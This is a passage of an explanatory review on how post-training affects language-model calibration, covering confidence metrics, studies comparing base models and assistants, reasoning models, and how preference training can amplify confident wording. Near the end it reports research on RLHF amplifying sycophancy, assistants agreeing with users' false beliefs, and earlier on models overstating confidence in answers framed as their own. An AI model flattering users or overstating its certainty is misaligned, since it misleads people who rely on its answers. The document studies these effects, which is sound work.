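# Calibration of language-model confidence after post-training, and the commercial incentive to answer confidently

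## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only half are correct, it is overconfident, and if 90% are correct, it is underconfident. The idea comes from forecasting. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

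Calibration describes a set of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. It is also separate from accuracy. A model with very little knowledge can be perfectly calibrated if it gives its guesses low confidence, and a model that gets most questions right can be badly miscalibrated if it gives its mistakes the same confidence as its correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. Users of the model whose confidence tracks correctness know which answers to double-check, while users of the other have to check every answer or none.

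### From base model to assistant

A model's calibration depends a good deal on how its developers trained it. They start with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

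Those later stages make up post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the model still predicts the next token, but it trains on carefully chosen questions with good answers so that it learns to imitate those answers.

Developers often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, omits the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the compared pairs.

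The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests, and rewards the model if it is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR under that name, as a last stage after SFT and preference tuning. Its use has grown quickly since. By Lambert's count, post-training accounted for only about 5% of the computing used for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made the method famous. Reinforcement learning now takes an increasing share at the leading developers.

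Calibration depends on how each training stage scores the model. Pretraining and SFT score it on the probability it assigned to the actual next token. RLHF and RLVR, in their usual form, score the finished answer, and the reward does not depend on whether the model's probabilities were accurate.

### Why next-word prediction favours calibration

At every position in a text, a base model puts out a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of

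$$-\log \hat p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

A token adds little to this sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and a lot if the model gave it 0.01. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we score only whether the top answer is right, the expected log loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, and argue that a well-trained base model should already have made improvements this easy.

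Kalai and colleagues have a compact version of the argument. Take the set T of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. The slope of the loss at s = 1 then works out as

$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(T) - p(T),$$

the probability the model gives to those texts minus their real frequency. If the two differ, a small rescaling in one direction lowers the loss, so training still has something to gain. This only secures calibration at one threshold, which is weaker than calibration at every level of confidence.

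Training with a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. The true probabilities give the lowest loss of all predictors, but a real model can represent only some predictors, and these may not include the true probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which logistic regression is badly miscalibrated, although a constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated on the same data. They prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its output probabilities would reduce the loss by much. Large neural networks can easily represent such adjustments, but logistic regression cannot.

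The loss also has to be low on new data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, even though they were trained to minimize cross-entropy. Once such a network gets nearly all of its training images right, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, but the extra confidence is unwarranted on new images. Many language models pass through their training text only about once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues think this may explain why the two generations of networks differ in calibration.

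To lower its confidence in a whole answer, a model has to change the probability of the answer's first word, before it generates the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated only when it can predict its likely answers from the question alone. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the model, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

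When base models reasoned step by step before answering, they became underconfident on the mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples. The theory assumes that training finds every easy adjustment, but the proofs cover only weaker versions of this assumption, so much of the support comes from the experiments. The theory does not cover models trained on rewards, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early record of RLHF making calibration worse.

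### Three places where confidence appears

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns internally to the words of its answer. For an answer of several tokens, it is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the question and the preceding tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give the whole answer a probability of 0.36. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of a single token, the letter of the chosen option. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "I am 80% sure". Hedging ("it was possibly Lisbon") and abstaining, which means declining to answer, can also indicate doubt. People who use a chatbot see only the text, so they can judge its confidence only from stated confidence, hedges and abstentions. The developers of leading commercial models often withhold token probabilities even from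 programmers.

These signals can differ. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put multiple-choice questions in seven languages to 23 variants of openly available models. The probability of the option letter was the best-calibrated signal, followed by hedged phrases and then written percentages. The percentages bunched on multiples of five, and some were below 25%, which makes little sense when blind guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Asking for a hedge also made the letter's probability less well calibrated. The average gap between that probability and the model's accuracy was 11 percentage points when a model only had to pick a letter, and 28 points when, after seeing five examples, it also had to word its answer with a suitable degree of confidence. The models were all small or medium-sized,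 so the ranking may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten people per language to read hedged answers and give lower and upper bounds for how confident the AI seemed that it was right. The English speakers' ranges were on average 23 points wide. Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least confident phrases. So a hedge that is well calibrated for one reader may be miscalibrated for another, and researchers who convert "probably" into a single number are choosing one interpretation among several.

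### Measuring calibration

Three hypothetical models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right. Model A states 100% confidence every time. Model B states 70% every time. Model C states 90% on 600 questions and gets 540 of them right, then states 40% on the other 400 and gets 160 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 100% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
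| B | always 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% or 40% | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The simplest tool for checking calibration is a reliability diagram, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Model A has a single point far below the diagonal, B has one point on it at 70%, and C has two points on it, at 40% and 90%. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains. A point far from the line may represent three answers or three thousand.

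Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\bigr|.$$

Here N is the number of answers and n_m is the number in bin m. For model A the sum has one term, |0.70 − 1.00| = 0.30. Any model that always answers with full confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, so it is calibrated only if it is never wrong. Such a model can therefore improve its ECE just by learning more facts. At 95% accuracy its ECE is 0.05, but it still expresses full confidence in the 5% of answers that are wrong.

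ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. If a model's confidence is 49% on questions it always gets right and 51% on an equal number it always gets wrong, a bin boundary at 50% gives an ECE of 0.51. Changing both confidence levels to exactly 50% reduces the ECE to zero, even though each moves by only one percentage point. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, some of which avoid such jumps. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts 82 major metrics.

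Model B's weakness is more serious. It gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one, even though its ECE is perfect. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this constant predictor as their first argument against relying on calibration alone. Real models' scores can come close to this pattern. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, warns that ECE may look low when a model's confidence scores fall within a narrow range around its average accuracy.

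Matta and colleagues add that calibration always depends on the set of questions as well as the model. Suppose B states 70% confidence on every question, and gets 95% of its history questions and 45% of its chemistry questions right. If there are equal numbers of each, B is perfectly calibrated overall, but a chemist who relies on its 70% gets badly overconfident answers.

The Brier score does distinguish B from C. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

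$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. To see why, let p be the real chance that an answer is right and q the stated one. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, a forecaster with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for stating 70%. Cross-entropy is also a proper score, but it is much harsher than Brier, with an infinite penalty for a single wrong answer at 100% confidence.

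*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. Model A's calibration penalty of 0.09 raises its score to 0.30. Model B's score stays at 0.21. Model C's score falls by 0.06 to 0.15 for resolution, which is its success in sorting questions into ones it mostly gets right and ones it mostly gets wrong. The drawback of a single score is that it mixes these components. A model that always states 100% and is right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.10, better than C's 0.15, only because it makes fewer mistakes.

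AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, looks only at the sorting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(q^+ > q^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q^+ = q^-).$$

Models A and B have only ties, so both score 0.5, no better than chance. Model C has 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 129,600 of them, and 70,800 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 165,000 out of 210,000, or 0.79.

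But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. If model C stated 99% wherever it now states 90%, and 95% wherever it now states 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but its ECE would rise from zero to 0.27.

In practice, the difference between B and C is large. Someone who wants to act only on answers with at least an 80% chance of being right can take 600 answers from C, 90% of which will be correct, but has no way to choose among B's answers. Matta and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single real model, a Qwen reasoning model that answered 1,500 difficult factual questions. When they asked it afterwards how likely each answer was to be right, it nearly always said it was close to certain, and the AUROC was 0.56. When they instead took 16 answers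 per question and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence, the AUROC rose to 0.83. Calibration also improved greatly, with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps falling from 0.78 to 0.25.

Even the better signal did not follow the rules of probability. On 31% of the two-step questions in another test, confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone with the first step's answer supplied. This is inconsistent, because getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right. The model's beliefs may be inconsistent, or agreement between samples may not reveal what the model believes. Matta and colleagues accept that their test cannot always distinguish between these explanations.

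### Why free-form answers are harder

All of these measures require a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Multiple-choice questions supply both. With free-form answers, even the confidence is hard to measure. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of one belief is spread over many strings of words. Averaging the token probabilities doesn't solve this, because the average largely reflects how fluent the text is. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions, the ECE was 0.54 for average token probability and 0.49 for hedged phrases. Both results were very poor, and hedged phrases now did better than token probability, the reverse of their ranking with the options included.

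Grouping sampled answers by meaning works better for short questions, but measuring the confidence of one answer takes 16 or 50 samples, and usually a second language model to decide which samples mean the same thing. The method is also sensitive to how a question is worded. In tests by Matta and colleagues, paraphrasing a question changed the measured confidence by 16 points on average.

Longer answers are harder to judge as correct or incorrect. Mathematics problems have final answers and code can be tested, but a page of medical advice may contain nine true claims and one false one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard long answers as the part of the field that still lacks an agreed definition. Such a page has no single confidence to compare with a single outcome until someone decides how to divide it into parts and grade them.

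## What does post-training do to calibration?

Most before-and-after comparisons have found that post-training makes a model's token probabilities overconfident. Results for stated confidence are more mixed, and models that reason at length before answering often state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary assistants do.

### The first comparisons

In the earliest of these comparisons, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They took the probability of each option letter as the model's confidence. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples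 in the prompt. It became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it.

In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of their models trained with RLHF, which looked very miscalibrated. They expected this, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 2.5, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes roughly 86% to 14%. This preserves the order of the options and adds no knowledge, so RLHF had apparently inflated the model's confidence without erasing its information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath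 and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

The best-known comparison is a pair of reliability diagrams that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Both use the probabilities the model gave to the options A to D on a subset of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". A loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, because the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, so outsiders can't tell from the diagrams which part of it was responsible.

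### Which stage does the damage?

With openly available models, researchers can measure calibration after each stage of training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) first tested Pythia, a family of base models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. Token probabilities were better calibrated in larger models and became better calibrated as pretraining went on. The researchers then applied SFT to LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, using one of two datasets. Alpaca consists of questions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant consists of conversations that volunteers wrote.

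SFT generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca did the most harm. On MMLU, one pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, but further passes quickly made it worse. SFT uses a proper loss, but repeated passes through a small dataset probably make the model overconfident in the same way as the image classifiers of 2017. The damage was slight when Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters.

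The researchers then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to calibration. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because GPT-4 ranked the answers instead of people. They also used LoRA again, which had limited the damage from SFT and may have done the same for RLHF.

Results from Nakkiran and colleagues suggest the opposite. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it, one after SFT and one after both SFT and DPO. They again measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, since pretraining and SFT use a proper loss and DPO does not.

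Both stages of post-training can probably worsen calibration, in proportions that depend on the data and the training recipe. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the assistants built on them. Averaged over seven tasks, every assistant had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. In the 7-billion-parameter models tracked through these stages, confidence rose at each stage, whether or not accuracy did.

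He and colleagues also identified a complication that affects all such comparisons. A base model may not begin its reply with an option letter at all, since it could just as well continue the text in some other way. The probability of an answer y to a question x is therefore a product,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x),$$

where F is the format of replying with a letter. Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of starting with a letter, and would choose B in 70% of those cases. The raw probability of B is only 28%, so the model looks underconfident even if 70% is exactly right. A few worked examples in the prompt bring the chance of the right format close to one, and He and colleagues found that base models were then well calibrated. Ideally, post-training would do the same and leave the choice between answers alone. In their tests it changed both, and worked examples could not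 restore the assistants' calibration.

### Newer models, and confidence in words

The pattern persists in more recent models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on MMLU, each before and after post-training. It measured the probability each model assigned to the option letters and the percentage the model stated when asked how likely an option was to be correct.

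| Model | Accuracy | ECE, option letters | ECE, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

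All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated after post-training. Part of the loss in calibration came from the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the post-trained models with and without it. For the option letters, post-training alone raised expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 13 percentage points, and the template added almost three more.

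Other groups report errors of similar size. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an uncorrected ECE of 25% on medical exam questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and DPO, and 21% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls this miscalibration "a universal issue" across models and methods of preference training, and repairs it with further fine-tuning.

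The right-hand column of the table seems to conflict with an influential earlier result. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) examined whether RLHF models give usable confidence estimates when asked. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. The researchers could not get token probabilities for most of these models, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed to estimate the model's own probability. They compared this estimate with the percentage the model stated alongside its answer.

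On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement between samples. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.068 and 0.140. Calibration was much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.350 for stated confidence and 0.445 for agreement. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.198. Claude 1's stated confidence, however, was slightly worse calibrated than agreement on two of the three sets of questions.

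Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement between samples in the same post-trained models, so their result doesn't show that post-training improved stated confidence. For GPT-4 on trivia, the advantage of stated confidence also came mostly from its overall level. After the researchers rescaled both signals with a fitted temperature, agreement between samples had the slightly better Brier score, 0.077 against 0.084. Stated confidence kept its lead on the other two sets of questions.

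The two studies also measured confidence in different answers. Tian and colleagues measured a model's confidence in the answer it had chosen, which on trivia is usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that stated 100% every time would have an ECE of 0.75 on that test, and Gemma 3 4B came close with 0.71. So a post-trained model may state reasonable confidence in its preferred answer and still state far too much in a wrong answer that a researcher supplies.

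### A model's own answers

A related experiment in the same work tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a finished model a question and one possible answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer, word for word, either in the user's turn or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it.

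Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points for stated percentages, 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high", and 16 for the probability of the word "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct. The difference varied a lot between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

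The researchers supplied all four options as the model's "own" answers, including ones it would not have picked, so they measured the effect of an answer's place in the conversation. ECE was also lower when the answer came from the user, but if most of the answers are wrong and the model is overconfident, almost anything that lowers its confidence will improve its ECE. The result still matters for ordinary use, because someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is will normally be asking about an answer in the assistant's turn, where its confidence is most inflated.

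### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The early studies of reinforcement learning looked at RLHF. For RLVR, a common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, each of which earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each solution against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

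where m is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. A wrong solution gets the same score whether the model was nearly certain of it or very doubtful.

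In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, sampling eight answers per problem. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end it was almost equally confident in all its answers.

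ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises, so Ma and colleagues used a variant that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though GRPO improved the model's accuracy. RLCR, a method that adds a calibration term to the reward, reduced the overconfidence but gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO. The evidence is limited because it covers one fairly small model and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Ma and colleagues also describe what they tracked as "average predicted confidence", which could mean either stated or internal confidence.

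A controlled comparison suggests that reinforcement learning can harm a model's confidence at one point in an answer and make it more useful at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of mathematics problems, using a different method for each. One copy was trained with SFT on correct solutions from a stronger "teacher" model, another with GRPO, and the third with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

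Li and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few candidates for the next token. They measured it before, during and after the reasoning, and asked at each point whether it could guide a practical decision.

A model's confidence before it starts reasoning should indicate whether it will solve the problem. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.594 over four sets of problems. Distillation raised this to 0.644, SFT lowered it to 0.526, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320. A score below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. However, this early confidence is measured only from the first token of the solution, so it may partly reflect how consistently the model opens with the same phrase.

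A drop in confidence during reasoning can be a reason to abandon a solution and save computing power. The SFT model gave the clearest gains on competition problems. When the researchers stopped low-confidence solutions to cut the token budget to 30%, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement-learning model reached 25.1% at half the budget but fell back to 22.9% at 30%.

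After the reasoning, the order of the models changed again. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, either among all of them or among only the 10% with the highest confidence. Using only the top 10% raised the reinforcement-learning model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Later in its reasoning, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its correct ones.

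The confidence score is not a probability, so these results concern only ranking and are compatible with the rise in overconfidence that Ma and colleagues measured.

### Models that reason before answering

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of newer training methods. It compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary assistants from the same families. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying error. The count may therefore be slightly off, but the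 other models show the same pattern.

On trivia, for instance, the assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129, compared with 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 71.8% and 72.7%. The assistant placed more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence bands, while the reasoning model used a wider range. Higher accuracy can't explain the gains in general, because on a harder set of factual questions the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, yet had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

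Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause by interrupting the models at regular points in their reasoning and asking for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their reasoning progressed. The ordinary assistants, which also reasoned step by step, showed no consistent improvement.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. When they removed the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced, ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing phrases like "maybe" and "I think" raised it to 0.109, but AUROC improved because the model now used almost only two confidence bands and sorted its answers between them fairly well.

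Ordinary assistants could get much of the same benefit without further training. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning into the prompt, the ECE of the assistant GLM-4 on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This suggests that the gain comes from what the model writes before it states its confidence. A model that has just written down two plausible alternatives to its answer has evidence of doubt that a model answering at once lacks. Simply forcing the reasoning models to write more brought no reliable improvement.

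The reasoning models were still overconfident. R1-Distill's stated confidence was rarely below 55%. On the harder factual questions, it got 49% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.195.

### How far the kind of confidence explains the disagreement

Yoon and colleagues' result is compatible with the claim that post-training harms calibration. They compared the stated confidence of reasoning models with that of already post-trained assistants, whereas the GPT-4 diagrams compare the token probabilities of an assistant and its base model. A reasoning model could easily state its confidence more accurately than an ordinary assistant and still have less well-calibrated token probabilities than its own base model.

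The result is also weaker evidence about RLVR than it may seem, because R1-Distill acquired its reasoning by imitation, and reasoning examples in a prompt had a similar effect. Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by testing one model before and after GRPO, with long reasoning switched off. RLVR may well both raise confidence through the reward and teach the model a style of reasoning that reveals doubts.

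Studies that compare base models with the assistants trained from them on multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities to measure confidence, mostly agree that confidence rises more than accuracy. The method of analysis still affects the result. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, varied the models, tasks, calibration measures and ways of extracting confidence. Their initial results were mixed, but under stricter conditions post-training consistently made calibration worse.

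Two studies of Qwen3 still conflict, and the kind of confidence measured cannot explain why. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the base models, across model sizes and on all three confidence measures compared. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3 and found a higher ECE after post-training with every measure they tried, including both internal and stated confidence. The difference must therefore come from the questions, the prompts or the scoring. The prompt is a plausible cause, because He and colleagues found that a base model can look badly calibrated simply because it does not reply in the expected format. Scoring all four options rather than only the chosen one could also matter, as it did for stated percentages.

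## Why does training on human preferences favour confident wording?

RLHF trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, and the reward model learns from people's choices between answers. If those people even slightly disfavour answers that express doubt, training can give the language model a strong tendency to word its answers confidently.

### From choices to rewards

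A reward model reads a question x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ at

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point gap raises the probability for the higher-reward answer to about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to lower the average of −log P, where P is the probability assigned to the rater's choice. This is the cross-entropy loss again, so a well-fitted reward model accurately predicts the raters' choices, including their biases. An answer's truth affects its reward only as far as it affected those choices.

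Suppose raters compare hedged and plain answers of equal quality and choose the hedged one 40% of the time. The reward model then learns to score plain answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

### How a small bias grows

In the next stage, developers train the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

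Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart their probabilities are. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Dividing by a small λ magnifies every reward gap. With λ = 0.1, the gap of ln 1.5 multiplies the odds against hedging by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that hedged half the time would then hedge about 2% of the time, and one that hedged 90% of the time would fall to about 14%. With λ = 1, the first model would hedge 40% of the time, which is how often the raters chose hedged answers.

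Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to study why assistants agree with users' false beliefs, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour. A behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average value of e^{r/λ} than those that don't. Because the exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. This kind of training can't create a behaviour that the starting model never shows, or reduce one that it always shows.

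The 2% figure describes an optimum, which real training approaches only if it runs long enough, and it assumes that hedged and plain answers differ in nothing else. A small reward gap can also have a large effect without reinforcement learning. Some developers sample several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If the answers are otherwise equal, a hedged one is kept only when every sample is hedged. With four samples from a model that hedges half the time, this happens one time in 16, however small the reward gap is.

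### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched for hedges and for strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", in four preference datasets behind a widely used open reward model. Hedges were less common in the texts that raters chose (4.47%) than in those they rejected (5.02%). Strengtheners were also slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%).

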